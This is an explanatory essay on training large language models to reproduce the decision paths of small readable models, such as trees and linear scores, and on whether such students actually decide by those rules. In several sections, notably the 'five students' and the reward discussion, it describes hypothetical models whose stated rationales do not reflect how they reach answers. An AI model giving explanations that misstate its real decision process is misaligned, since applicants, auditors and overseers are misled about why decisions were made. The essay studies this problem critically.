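# Training a large language model to give a small model's explanations: does it compute the small model's rule or repeat its text?

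## Small readable models, and what it means to train a large model on their explanations

Decision trees, linear scores and rule lists are small predictive models whose whole calculation a person can follow by hand. Scoring models are especially common in credit and healthcare, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), because staff can apply them with almost no computing. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow its calculation by hand.

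Researchers have recently begun to combine small readable models with large language models. They write out the small model's explanations of its own decisions as sentences and train the large model to produce such sentences itself. A small readable model used alongside a larger one is usually called a surrogate. The large model can learn to write like the surrogate, but it is harder to determine whether it also learns to make decisions the way the surrogate does.

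### Three kinds of readable model

A decision tree puts an input through a sequence of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Here is a small one for loan applications:

```
Is the debt ratio above 40%?
├─ yes: are savings above $5,000?
│       ├─ yes: approve
│       └─ no:  deny
└─ no:  are there more than two missed payments?
        ├─ yes: deny
        └─ no:  approve
```

Take an applicant with a debt ratio of 46%, savings of $3,000 and two missed payments. The first test comes out yes, the second no, and the tree denies the loan. That sequence of tests is the applicant's decision path, and as a training sentence it reads:

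> The debt ratio is 46%, which is above 40%. Savings are $3,000, which is not above $5,000. Decision: deny.

Missed payments do not appear in the explanation because the tree does not use them on this branch. The explanation is exact in that every applicant who meets the same two conditions gets the same answer, whatever else the application contains. In *ReSS*, a method for training language models on tree paths, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat the path as a set of conditions sufficient for the prediction.

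A linear score multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A three-feature score for the same lender might be

score = 45 − (debt ratio in %) + 2 × (savings in thousands of dollars) − 5 × (missed payments)

with approval for any score above zero. The training text for the same applicant lists the weighted contributions one at a time:

> Start at 45. Debt ratio: −1 × 46 = −46, total −1. Savings: 2 × 3 = 6, total 5. Missed payments: −5 × 2 = −10, total −5. The total is not above 0. Decision: deny.

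The starting value and the contributions add up exactly to the score, so this explanation is exact too, but neither model's explanation is true of the other model. Both models deny the loan. The missed payments lower the applicant's score by ten points, while the tree doesn't use them. Without missed payments, the applicant would score 5 and the scoring model would approve the loan, but the tree would still deny it.

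A rule list holds if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches gives the answer. The loan tree turns into one without loss:

1. If the debt ratio is above 40% and savings are above $5,000, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the debt ratio is above 40%, deny.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than two missed payments, deny.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that any decision tree can be converted this way, with one rule per leaf. The applicant above falls under rule 2. A full explanation has to mention that rule 1 was checked first and did not apply, since a debt ratio above 40% does not lead to denial on its own.

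Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to an opaque model's prediction. Rudin and colleagues argue that sparse trees and sparse linear models do not need these tools, because anyone can see which variables the model uses and how. This depends on the model's size. A tree with a thousand leaves still has an exact path for every applicant, but no one can hold the whole tree in mind.

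The path is an exact and complete account of why the tree denied the loan, but it is not evidence that low savings lead to default or that the denial was a good decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

### Distillation, and the same thing backwards

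A neural network computes its output through layers of numbers, called activations, rather than by following a path that can be printed out. These activations are hard to interpret individually. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain that the effect of any one unit in a hidden layer depends on the activations of all the other units in that layer. They advised giving up on explaining a network's decisions unit by unit, and used distillation instead.

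Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all the possible answers, which carry more information than the correct answer alone. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities.

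Frosst and Hinton kept the large teacher but used a "soft" decision tree as the student, in which each node sends an image left or right with a learned probability. Trained on the true labels, the tree classified at most 94.45% of the test digits correctly. With the network's predictions mixed into the targets, it reached 96.76%, against 99.21% for the network itself. The tree imitates the network's input-output function, they wrote, "but works in a completely different way". The attraction was that the tree then made the decisions in place of the network, so its explanations came from the model that was deciding.

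Explanations still usually go from a large model to a small one. *TLRD* (2026), for example, uses a large model to write structured rationales for tabular records and then trains a small language model on them.

Training a large language model on a tree's explanations reverses the usual direction of distillation, since the small readable model is the teacher and the large opaque model is the student. The loan tree outputs only "approve" or "deny", not a rich set of probabilities, so the extra information in each training example comes from the written path.

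Yi and colleagues argue that even though a tree is already readable, a language model can make its explanations more useful. The tree's rules are faithful to the tree but consist of bare thresholds, which mean little to someone outside the field, and a language model can put them into the terms of medicine or finance. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained the student to imitate simple classifiers so that a program could check both its answers and its explanations. One of their teachers was a fictional mortgage-review tree. Another was a linear score whose training text listed weighted contributions with a running total, much like the loan score above.

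The training method is fine-tuning. Researchers start from a language model that already handles text, supply examples of the input and the wanted output, and adjust the model's weights until the wanted output becomes more probable. For the loan tree, the input would be "Debt ratio: 46%. Savings: $3,000. Missed payments: 2." and the output would be the path written out earlier. Cahlik and colleagues built their training sets from 2,000 inputs each and went through them once. If x is the application in words, z the rationale and y the answer, fine-tuning on n examples minimises

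−(1/n) Σ log π(z, y | x)

where π is the probability that the student gives to that text. (Yi and colleagues also include a fixed task prompt.)

The loss in this formula depends only on the probabilities the student gives to text, not on its activations. Two students that give the same probabilities to the same sentences therefore have the same loss, even if only one of them carries out the tree's tests internally.

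Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular implementation. On this view, a transfer has worked when the outputs match, even if the mechanism has changed. For Frosst and Hinton, that change was harmless, even useful, because the readable model then made the decisions. In the reversed set-up, where a large model learns from a small one, the opaque model makes the decisions instead of the model whose procedure can be read.

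### What the surrogate is a surrogate of

What the student's sentences explain depends in the first place on where the surrogate came from.

Suppose the lender fits the loan tree to its own records of who repaid. The tree is then a compact guess at a pattern in those records. *ReSS* uses this approach on two medical and three financial datasets. A student that writes "savings are not above $5,000" gives the tree's reason, which is based on a regularity in the data. The procedure never examines how the student decides. *ReSS* reports improvements of up to 10% over decision trees and standard fine-tuning. A student that is more accurate than its tree must disagree with the tree about some cases. In those cases the tree's path leads to a different answer, so that path can't have produced the student's answer.

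If the lender instead buys verdicts from a scoring company whose model is secret, and fits the tree to those verdicts, the tree approximates the company's model. A student that recites the tree's paths is then describing the company's model secondhand. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how informative such a surrogate can be. The researchers gave 20,000 simulated patients to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, and fitted regressions to the answers. In the regression for GPT-4, estimates of kidney function were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients, a racial adjustment that medicine has abandoned. The difference was 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a different language model were fine-tuned on explanations from the GPT-4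 regression, it would describe an adjustment that may be absent from its own estimates.

Such a surrogate can mislead even about the model it approximates. Rudin points out that an explanation model which agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that close agreement does not show that the two use the same features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match one that uses only age and criminal history. The linear model therefore could not show whether COMPAS depends on race beyond those correlations.

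The remaining option is to fit the surrogate to the student. The lender runs thousands of applications through the language model, fits a tree to its answers, and trains that same model to write the tree's paths. The text then describes the right model, but it only summarizes how the model's answers depend on the applications, not how the model computes them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, come close to this arrangement. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents, each with random weights for five attributes of an option such as a condo. They then estimated each model's weights by fitting logistic regressions to its new choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Such a regression finds weights that reproduce the choices, but it doesn't show that the network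 computes a weighted sum. When they later trained the models to report their weights, they deliberately used the intended weights as the correct answers, not the regression estimates.

A surrogate of the student can also go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on explanations may change how the student behaves. If it does, the labels describe an earlier version of the model. For example, a tree that matched the student's loan decisions may fit them less well after the student is trained on that tree's paths.

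Cahlik and colleagues made some teachers themselves, generating a tree and a set of linear weights at random and designing a mortgage tree by hand. Explanations from a random tree describe only that tree, so they would not help a bank, but they suit an experiment because a student cannot guess the tree from general knowledge.

### A perfect record, and what it leaves open

Even if the student returns the loan tree's answer and writes out the tree's path correctly for every application anyone has tried, that doesn't show how it reached each answer. It may have carried out the tests in the path, or it may have reached the answer some other way and written the path because that is the text that goes with such an application.

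Whether the student computes the tree's rule or repeats its text matters to the applicant. Suppose someone with a 46% debt ratio and $3,000 in savings reads that their savings were too low, saves another $3,000 and applies again. The tree would approve the second application. But if the student was actually weighing the two missed payments, it may reject the applicant again, and the explanation will not have helped them.

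Rules on credit require explanations that describe how a decision was actually made. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary on notices of denial, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The creditor must give the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. In a February 2025 judgment involving the credit-information firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in an automated decision. On the plain wording, a path from a tree that the student does not use would fail both standards, even if it described the tree accurately.

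An auditor can check the loan tree in a minute, because it has only three inputs, and confirm that postcode is not one of them. This result applies to the language model only if that model uses the tree's rule to decide. If the lender gives the language model the application as submitted, the model receives the applicant's name, address and employer along with the three numbers, and an audit of the tree can't show whether any of these extra details affected its decision.

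## How trees, linear models and rules are turned into training text

In *ReSS*, a large language model, GPT-4.1, turns a tree's paths into training text for a smaller one. Yi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They fit a decision tree to labelled records and choose its settings, including a maximum depth of four to seven tests, by accuracy on held-out data.
2. They keep only the training records that the tree classifies correctly.
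3. They extract the decision path for each of these records.
4. They give GPT-4.1 the record, the path and the correct label. It has to write a rationale that takes the path's conditions in order, uses no other features and never mentions a tree.
5. They make altered copies of each record that still follow the same path, and GPT-4.1 writes rationales for those too.
6. They fine-tune Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion weights, to produce the rationale and then the label.

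After training, the student works from the record alone, without the tree or GPT-4.1.

The loan applicant has a debt ratio of 46%, savings of $3,000 and two missed payments. An altered copy could have a debt ratio of 52% and savings of $1,200, because the tree would send that applicant down the same path. A debt ratio of 38% would lead down a different path. This path doesn't test missed payments, so they can take any value, and the method sometimes replaces an untested feature with the word "unknown". One of the datasets, on diabetes, has 614 training records. The researchers kept the records that the tree classified correctly and added three altered copies of each. This produced 2,144 examples, so the tree must have classified about 536 records correctly.

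GPT-4.1 adds an argument that is not in the tree's path. Its instructions call for a closing summary that separates the conditions supporting the label from those opposing it and explains why the supporting ones outweigh the others, but a tree does not weigh conditions. In one published example, a home-loan application goes through five tests, one of which finds that the loan amount of 200 is above 166. GPT-4.1 counts the large loan against the applicant, then argues that a good credit history and a co-applicant's income outweigh it. In the tree, the loan amount only determines the next step on the path. For a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, the instructions tell GPT-4.1 to base its conclusion on the clinical meaning of the evidence, not on the structure of the rule. The training text therefore combines the tree's tests with an argument that resembles a linear score more than a decision path.

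GPT-4.1 can also misstate a record. In a published example about credit risk, the applicant has between 100 and 500 marks in savings, but its rationale gives the amount as 500 to 1,000.

Yi and colleagues drop the records that the tree gets wrong so that the student learns consistent rules. For example, they would drop an applicant who repaid a loan that the tree would have denied. The tree's answer and the true outcome differ only in the dropped records, so the remaining labels do not favor the tree's rule over any other way of predicting the outcome.

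### Accuracy and agreement

The student was more accurate than its tree on all five datasets. On the diabetes dataset, it classified 85.71% of the test patients correctly, compared with 76.62% for the tree and 78.78% for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees.

Two accuracies also limit how often two models can agree. Let a be the tree's accuracy, b the student's, and D the share of cases on which their answers differ. They differ wherever exactly one of them is right, so D is at least the gap between a and b. They can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so D is at most the sum of their error rates:

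|a − b| ≤ D ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

Here are the accuracies Yi and colleagues report, with the limits that follow from them. All figures are percentages except the number of test records.

| Dataset | Test records | Tree | Student | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77 | 76.62 | 85.71 | 9.09 | 37.67 |
| Home loans | 62 | 78.49 | 82.80 | 4.31 | 38.71 |
| Credit risk | 100 | 72.40 | 77.67 | 5.27 | 49.93 |
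| Alzheimer's disease | 759 | 73.12 | 76.07 | 2.95 | 50.81 |
| Loan default | 1,645 | 77.45 | 80.12 | 2.67 | 42.43 |

Some of these test sets are small. The accuracy gap on home loans is fewer than three applicants. On diabetes it is seven patients out of 77, averaged over three random splits of the data. The student's fidelity to the diabetes tree is therefore at most 90.91%, and given the accuracies it could be as low as 62.33%. Counting how often the student's answers match the tree's would give the actual figure, but the researchers report only accuracy.

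Yi and colleagues describe in detail one disagreement between the tree and the student, which they call "cherry-picked". The patient is 23, with a glucose reading of 179, a body mass index of 44.1, a raised family-history score and a diastolic blood pressure of 90. The patient is on the high side of all five tests on the tree's path, but the tree predicts "non-diabetic". The student wrote out the same five tests with the right numbers, added that all of them pointed towards diabetes, and correctly answered "diabetic". Yi and colleagues think the student had learned general medical patterns from the rationales. This is plausible, since a leaf can have an odd label when few training patients reach it.

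However, the student's text describes the tree incorrectly. It reproduces the five conditions on one of the tree's paths but not the answer at the end of that path, which is "non-diabetic". A tree labels each leaf by the majority of the training records that reach it, so the training text must have included at least one patient who met the same five conditions and had the answer "non-diabetic".

To find out where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers replaced feature names with neutral labels, such as "Feature_B" for glucose and "Feature_H" for age, and had GPT-4.1 list the comparisons without interpreting them. Students trained on these lists scored almost the same as the tree on every dataset, and lower than students trained on full rationales. Yi and colleagues conclude that the lists mainly convey the tree's structure, and that the rest of the gain comes from domain knowledge.

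Equal accuracy is weak evidence that students trained this way follow the tree closely, though they may well do so, since a list of comparisons and a label offer little else to learn from. A tree and a student that are each right on 76.62% of the diabetes cases can still disagree on up to 2 × 23.38 = 46.76% of them, which happens when they never err on the same patient. The researchers also trained a student on labels alone, without a tree, and its accuracy came within about three points of the tree's on every dataset. On loan default it scored 77.63%, against the tree's 77.45%. *Pando* (2026), which tests interpretability methods on models fine-tuned on randomly generated trees, does not claim that such models encode their policies as trees.

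Weaker trees hardly affected the *ReSS* student's accuracy. The student reached 76% with a credit-risk tree that was right only 68% of the time, and 77.92% with a diabetes tree that was right 71.42% of the time. That is good for someone who wants accurate predictions, but a student that decided by the tree's rule would have made the same errors as the weak tree.

GPT-4.1 did not reliably infer the tree's answer from the path either. In one comparison, it was given the record and the conditions on the path and had to infer the decision. On credit risk, it was right 60.33% of the time and the tree was right 72.40% of the time, so they must have disagreed on at least 12.07% of the applicants. To get the tree's answer from the conditions, a reader has to know which leaf they lead to and what label that leaf has. A reader who relies on what the conditions suggest about credit can reach a different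 answer.

### Checks on the rationales

Yi and colleagues counted three kinds of error in the student's rationales: features that are not in the record, wrong values, and false comparisons such as "46% is below 40%". They found neither of the first two on any dataset. The share of steps with a false comparison ranged from 0.22% on Alzheimer's disease to 1.80% on home loans. The student evidently copies and compares numbers well.

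However, these counts check the text against the record, not the tree. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 46%, the sentence "There are two missed payments, which is not more than two" would pass, even though the loan tree never applies that test to such an applicant.

Two further tests examine the student's own decision more directly. In the necessity test, the researchers replace features that the rationale mentions with "unknown", one to four at a time, and have the student write a new rationale and answer. If accuracy falls, they infer that the features were necessary. The sufficiency test does the same to features that the rationale leaves out, and accuracy should hold steady. On all five datasets, accuracy fell steeply as more of the mentioned features were replaced and barely changed when the others were. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that the rationales name the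 features the decision depends on.

However, the student had trained on inputs like those in only one of these tests. In the altered copies, "unknown" replaced only features off the path. A student of the loan tree would have seen "Savings: unknown" only for applicants with a debt ratio of 40% or less, for whom the tree does not use savings. That wording would be unfamiliar alongside a debt ratio of 46%, and accuracy may fall partly for that reason.

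In an appendix, the researchers partly answer this objection by repeating both tests on diabetes and Alzheimer's disease with a student trained without the altered copies. Its training had therefore not used "unknown" as a mask for either kind of feature. The contrast remained, so uneven training with "unknown" cannot have caused it in that experiment, although unfamiliar inputs may have deepened the fall in accuracy.

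The appendix also covers a student trained on rationales that GPT-4.1 wrote from the record and the label, without a path. Hiding the features this student mentioned lowered accuracy much less. On Alzheimer's disease, its rationales mentioned 14 of the 25 features on average, and hiding a mentioned feature sometimes lowered accuracy less than hiding an unmentioned one. Training on paths therefore seems to produce rationales that pick out features the student depends on.

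This does not show that the student uses those features as the tree does. A tree tests features because they predict the outcome, so any accurate model would suffer from losing them. Hiding the debt ratio and the savings, for example, would make the linear score less accurate as well as the tree. The sufficiency test can also miss features the student uses, because it measures overall accuracy and not individual answers. If hiding missed payments turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy would stay the same, and missed payments would look irrelevant even though the student was using them.

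### Explaining without training, and training from templates

In *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection*, Ziems, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the explanations but did not train a student. Their decision tree, at most four tests deep, separated harmless network traffic from threats with 98.7% accuracy. GPT-4 received the whole tree, the path taken through it and the tree's verdict, and explained the verdict in simple terms.

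To measure how well the explanations worked, the researchers quizzed ten people with a background in machine learning or security. A typical question was whether the outcome would have been the same if one value had been much smaller. Participants averaged 17.3 correct answers out of 25 with GPT-4's explanations and 12.4 with explanations from fixed templates, although scores varied widely between people. The tree makes every decision in this setup, so there is always an exact path for GPT-4 to describe, and a bad description doesn't change how the decision was made.

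Romaszewski, Sekuła and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Thicket*, trained a student on text made from templates. The teacher was a random forest of 100 decision trees, each at most two tests deep, that classify by majority vote. For every training record, they drew two trees at random from those that classified it correctly and turned the record's path through each tree into a line of text. For an iris flower, the line might record that a petal length of 4.80 is below 4.85 and a petal width of 1.40 is above 0.80, followed by the species label. They then fine-tuned the student, a small language model called FLAN-T5-base, on these lines.

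When comparisons were written in words ("is less than") instead of mathematical signs, a program could parse more than 99% of the student's explanations. With the signs, it could parse only 31% to 38%, often because the student had left the sign out.

The student classified flowers, wines and breast tumours about as accurately as the forest did. For each explanation, the researchers found all the training records that met its conditions and measured what share had the label it gave. One version of the student labelled every test wine correctly, but on average only 81.21% of the training wines that met its stated conditions had the stated label. Those conditions alone are too weak to support perfect labelling, so the student must have used other information to choose either the label or which conditions to state.

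A deeper problem with this teacher is that the forest's answer comes from a vote of 100 trees, but the rationale describes only one of them, drawn at random, and leaves out the count. The same record can also appear twice in the training data with different rationales, so the student has no single path to learn. A linear score with a few features avoids these problems because its whole calculation fits in a line or two of text, as in the running totals that Cahlik and colleagues used.

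### Rules taught through answers alone

An older approach teaches a rule without any explanatory text. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Their rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the sentiment of B.

They built the teacher out of the student at every step of training. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the student gives to answer y for sentence x, and let r(x, y) measure, from 0 to 1, how well that answer satisfies the rule. The teacher's probabilities are

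q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−C(1 − r(x, y)))

where C sets the strength of the rule. The researchers used C = 6. Suppose the student gives "The acting is fine but the plot is dull" a 60% chance of being positive, and gives the part after "but" a 20% chance. In their scheme r is then 0.6 for "positive" and 0.9 for "negative", and the teacher's probability for "positive" drops to about 20%. The student learns from a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the true labels. This loss concerns only the student's answers, although it is also possible to train a network's activations directly.

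On a standard set of film reviews, the original network was right 87.2% of the time, the student 88.8%, and the teacher, which applied the rule explicitly during the test, 89.3%. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018) therefore distinguishes projection, which alters a trained model's predictions directly, from distillation, which changes the training.

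The difference between them was larger on a second task, finding and classifying names in text. The original network scored 89.55 out of 100. Applying the rules explicitly raised the score to 91.18, but the student reached only 89.93 and so kept less than a quarter of the gain. Hu and colleagues explain that these rules link the labels of neighbouring words, so working out all the labels in a sentence together helps. The student had learned from the results of that procedure but did not carry it out.

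### Rationales with no small model behind them

In *TLRD* the teacher is itself a large language model, such as GPT-OSS-120B. It receives a record with its true label, statistics for the whole dataset and 16 similar records, and has to explain why the label is plausible. Its text therefore justifies an answer it was given, not one it had to work out. Feature attributions have a smaller role. For the two datasets with the most features, the researchers keep only the 15 that matter most to an ensemble of trees according to SHAP, and their prompts list the features in order of importance.

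The student learns to write the same kind of rationale from the record alone. In an example about loan default, it writes that 77.8% of defaulters and 70.4% of other borrowers share one of the applicant's features, and that several other details match those of similar borrowers who defaulted. Its input contains no statistics or similar borrowers, so it can only be producing these statements from what it learned in training.

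The statements are mostly accurate. In checks on four datasets, no student got more than three numbers wrong out of the thousands it cited. When the researchers removed the conclusions from the rationales, another model, GPT-5.5, could still infer the student's answer in 97% to 100% of cases. But nobody can calculate such a student's fidelity to a decision rule, because its teacher did not use one to reach the answers. *TLRD* acknowledges that the teacher may offer plausible but unsupported justifications, which the student learns to imitate.

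Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, also begin with examples from a stronger language model, in their case for mortgage decisions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the student produces several outputs for each application and training favours those that end in the correct decision. Training raised the student's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.723 to 0.897. The reward applies to the whole output, including the reasoning and explanation, and the researchers expect this to favour explanations that mention relevant factors. But the size of the reward depends only on whether the decision is correct, so a misleading explanation earns the same credit as an honest one if the right decision follows.

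Yi and colleagues compared the two kinds of rationale, using GPT-4.1 as the writer and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct as the student for both. Without altered copies in the training data, the student trained on rationales with paths scored 81.39% on the diabetes dataset, compared with 77.06% for the student trained on rationales without them. The path students were ahead on all five datasets, by 1.6 to 4.3 points. However, only their training data left out the records the tree got wrong. Some of those records will have been unusual or mislabelled, so cleaner data may explain part of the advantage.

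## Agreeing with a rule, stating it and computing by it

A student can agree with the loan tree and state it without computing by it. It agrees with the tree when it gives the answers the tree would give. It states the tree when its rationales give the tree's decision paths. It computes by the tree when its calculation carries out the tree's tests and uses the results to produce its answers.

Philosophers had already drawn a similar distinction for people. A cyclist rounding a corner moves as some complicated equations describe, but doesn't need to know the equations to stay upright, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* points out. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two sets of grammar rules that allow exactly the same English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one set and boys at another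 school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both sets fit what all the boys say, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes it truly, while guiding is "a matter of cause and effect".

Quine added that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. The schoolboys meet both this condition and the one about cause and effect. A language model can meet one without the other, since a student can write out a rule that has no effect on its answers, or compute by a rule that nobody trained it to write. Here, "computes" requires only Quine's condition about cause and effect, not that the student can state the rule.

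Quine distrusted that middle ground. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers implicitly follow one particular grammar, even if they can't state it, and that a different grammar allowing the same sentences would be wrong. Quine asked what could decide between the two grammars. Asking speakers which sentences are allowed can't, because both grammars give the same answers. The difference would have to show up in something else that speakers are disposed to do, such as which inferences they accept. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered this criticism, but argues that he did not. Either way, Quine's demand is a fair one to make about the loan tree. Anyone who says that a student computes by the tree, and not by some other rule with the same answers, should be able to name an observation that would differ between the two. Researchers have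 more observations to choose from than Quine did, because they can read and change a network's activations.

### Five students of the loan tree

Suppose that five students all write correct-looking paths.

1. The internal student runs the tree in its activations. It compares the debt ratio with 40%, makes the one further comparison that the branch calls for, and has its answer before it writes anything.
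2. The writing student reaches the answer only by writing the path. Each sentence it writes becomes input for the next. Without the path, it can only guess.
3. The savings student approves everyone with more than $5,000 in savings and denies everyone else. It produces the path separately, as the text that goes with such an application.
4. The justifying student picks an answer in some other way, perhaps from the general look of the application, and then writes a path that ends in that answer.
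5. The parallel student checks the conditions for all four leaves at once and gives the answer of the leaf whose conditions hold.

Asking for answers without a rationale identifies the writing student, because those answers don't match the tree's. Its rationale is still a true account of its written answers, since it produces them by working through the tree's tests in the text.

The justifying student is harder to catch. When it picks the tree's answer, its text can be perfect, because the correct path ends in that answer. When it picks the other answer, any complete path it writes to that answer must include at least one test result that is false of the applicant, because the applicant's true results lead to exactly one leaf. To approve the applicant with a 46% debt ratio and $3,000 in savings, the student would have to write that 46% is not above 40%, or that $3,000 is above $5,000, or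 get one of the numbers wrong. A program that compares the text with the application would detect the error. The program should also check the final answer against the tree, because a student can write a true path and attach the wrong answer, as the diabetes student of Yi and colleagues did.

To write correct paths, the savings student must compare the debt ratio with 40% somewhere in its network, because that comparison determines which sentence comes next. The network can therefore contain a working copy of the whole tree and use it to produce the text, while the answers come from savings alone. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes the general possibility as a "rogue model", with two systems, or two aspects of one system, one of which embodies the knowledge that a theory lays out. So finding the tree's tests in a student's activations is not enough to show that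 they produce its answers.

### How a wrong rule reaches 95%

The savings student uses one of the tree's three tests, but its fidelity can be high. Here are its answers next to the tree's:

| Debt ratio | Savings | Missed payments | Tree | Savings student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Above $5,000 | Any number | Approve | Approve |
| Above 40% | $5,000 or less | Any number | Deny | Deny |
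| 40% or less | Above $5,000 | Two or fewer | Approve | Approve |
| 40% or less | Above $5,000 | More than two | Deny | Approve |
| 40% or less | $5,000 or less | Two or fewer | Approve | Deny |
| 40% or less | $5,000 or less | More than two | Deny | Deny |

People with savings tend to pay on time. Suppose that "savings above $5,000" and "at most two missed payments" coincide for 90% of applicants, meaning that both are true or both are false. The savings student agrees with the tree on all of these, whichever of the two conditions the tree uses. Suppose also that half of the remaining 10% have a debt ratio above 40%. For them the tree uses savings, so the student agrees again. Its fidelity is

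90% + ½ × 10% = 95%

The other 5% are the disagreement set. They all have a debt ratio of 40% or less, and either good savings with many missed payments or poor savings with few. For example, if someone has a debt ratio of 30%, savings of $3,000 and one missed payment, the tree approves the loan and the savings student denies it, even though the path the student recites ends in "approve". If they instead have savings of $9,000 and four missed payments, the tree denies the loan and the student approves it.

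Random testing finds such applicants slowly. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and a sample needs 59 applicants to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Even then, a few mismatches look like ordinary errors. By contrast, on applicants chosen from the disagreement set, the savings student's fidelity is zero.

Someone has to suspect the savings rule before choosing these people, since a student that relied on debt alone would disagree with the tree about different people. For a tree this small, a tester can try all eight combinations of the three test results. That would rule out every other way of combining the three tests, but the student could still be using slightly different thresholds, such as $4,500 for savings. A tree with ten tests could have 1,024 combinations.

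The 95% also depends partly on the applicants. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn describes a box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse regularly comes before a single one, except after one particular signal. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern reflects the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the same box sent German words, the pattern would vanish. Similarly, if the lender expanded into a region where savings and payment history coincided for only 60% of applicants, with the rest again evenly split by debt, the savings student's fidelity would drop to 80% without any change in the student.

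### How closely students match their teachers

A student trained on a teacher's outputs may not agree with the teacher, even on the training data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to match a teacher's probabilities, without using the true labels. With a small network for handwritten digits and enough training images, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of the test set. With ResNet-56, a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, they agreed on less than 80% of the test images, even with the largest training set in that experiment.

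The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so a perfect copy was possible, but training did not produce one. In a simpler version of the experiment with a smaller network, student and teacher agreed on 78.95% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83.3% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student started from a mixture containing 37.5% of the teacher's final weights. Most students don't start with any of their teacher's weights, and a language model learning from a decision tree can't, because the tree has no network weights.

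Raw agreement can also mislead, because two models' accuracies limit how often they can disagree, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students in the same way on an independent teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. A similar comparison for the loan tree would need a second student, trained on the paths of a tree fitted to other records. If the first student agreed with the loan tree more often than the second did, only that difference would count as learned from the tree.

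A student of the loan tree has an easier job than these networks had, because it has to learn only three comparisons and can already read. The networks' low figures don't mean that such a student will fail, but they show that we can't assume a student matches its teacher just because it has the capacity to.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned student models, up to GPT-4, on the answers of much smaller teachers. The students picked up some of the teachers' errors but generally became more accurate than the teachers, and larger students copied the errors less. This fits the accuracy gap in *ReSS* and suggests another set of applicants to test. The tree gives a loan to someone with a 46% debt ratio, $9,000 in savings and eight missed payments, since it ignores missed payments on that branch. A student that relied on general knowledge of credit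 would probably refuse.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilling language models brought students' responses closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the correlation between this closeness, or fidelity, and the students' performance was weak and not statistically significant. The paper describes fidelity as alignment in reasoning patterns, but its measures compare the wording of the two responses and numerical summaries of their sentences. The savings student would score very well on these measures because its paths are word-perfect.

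### Same answers, different procedures

Complete agreement would still leave the procedure open. A computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5 might just be repeating its input. If it returns 126 for 6, it isn't, and

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

fits all six results. But the computer could also end the calculation by adding 2n − n instead of n, and no input would reveal that. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes this example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who was willing to accept either version as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the two versions make incompatible claims about the states the computer passes through.

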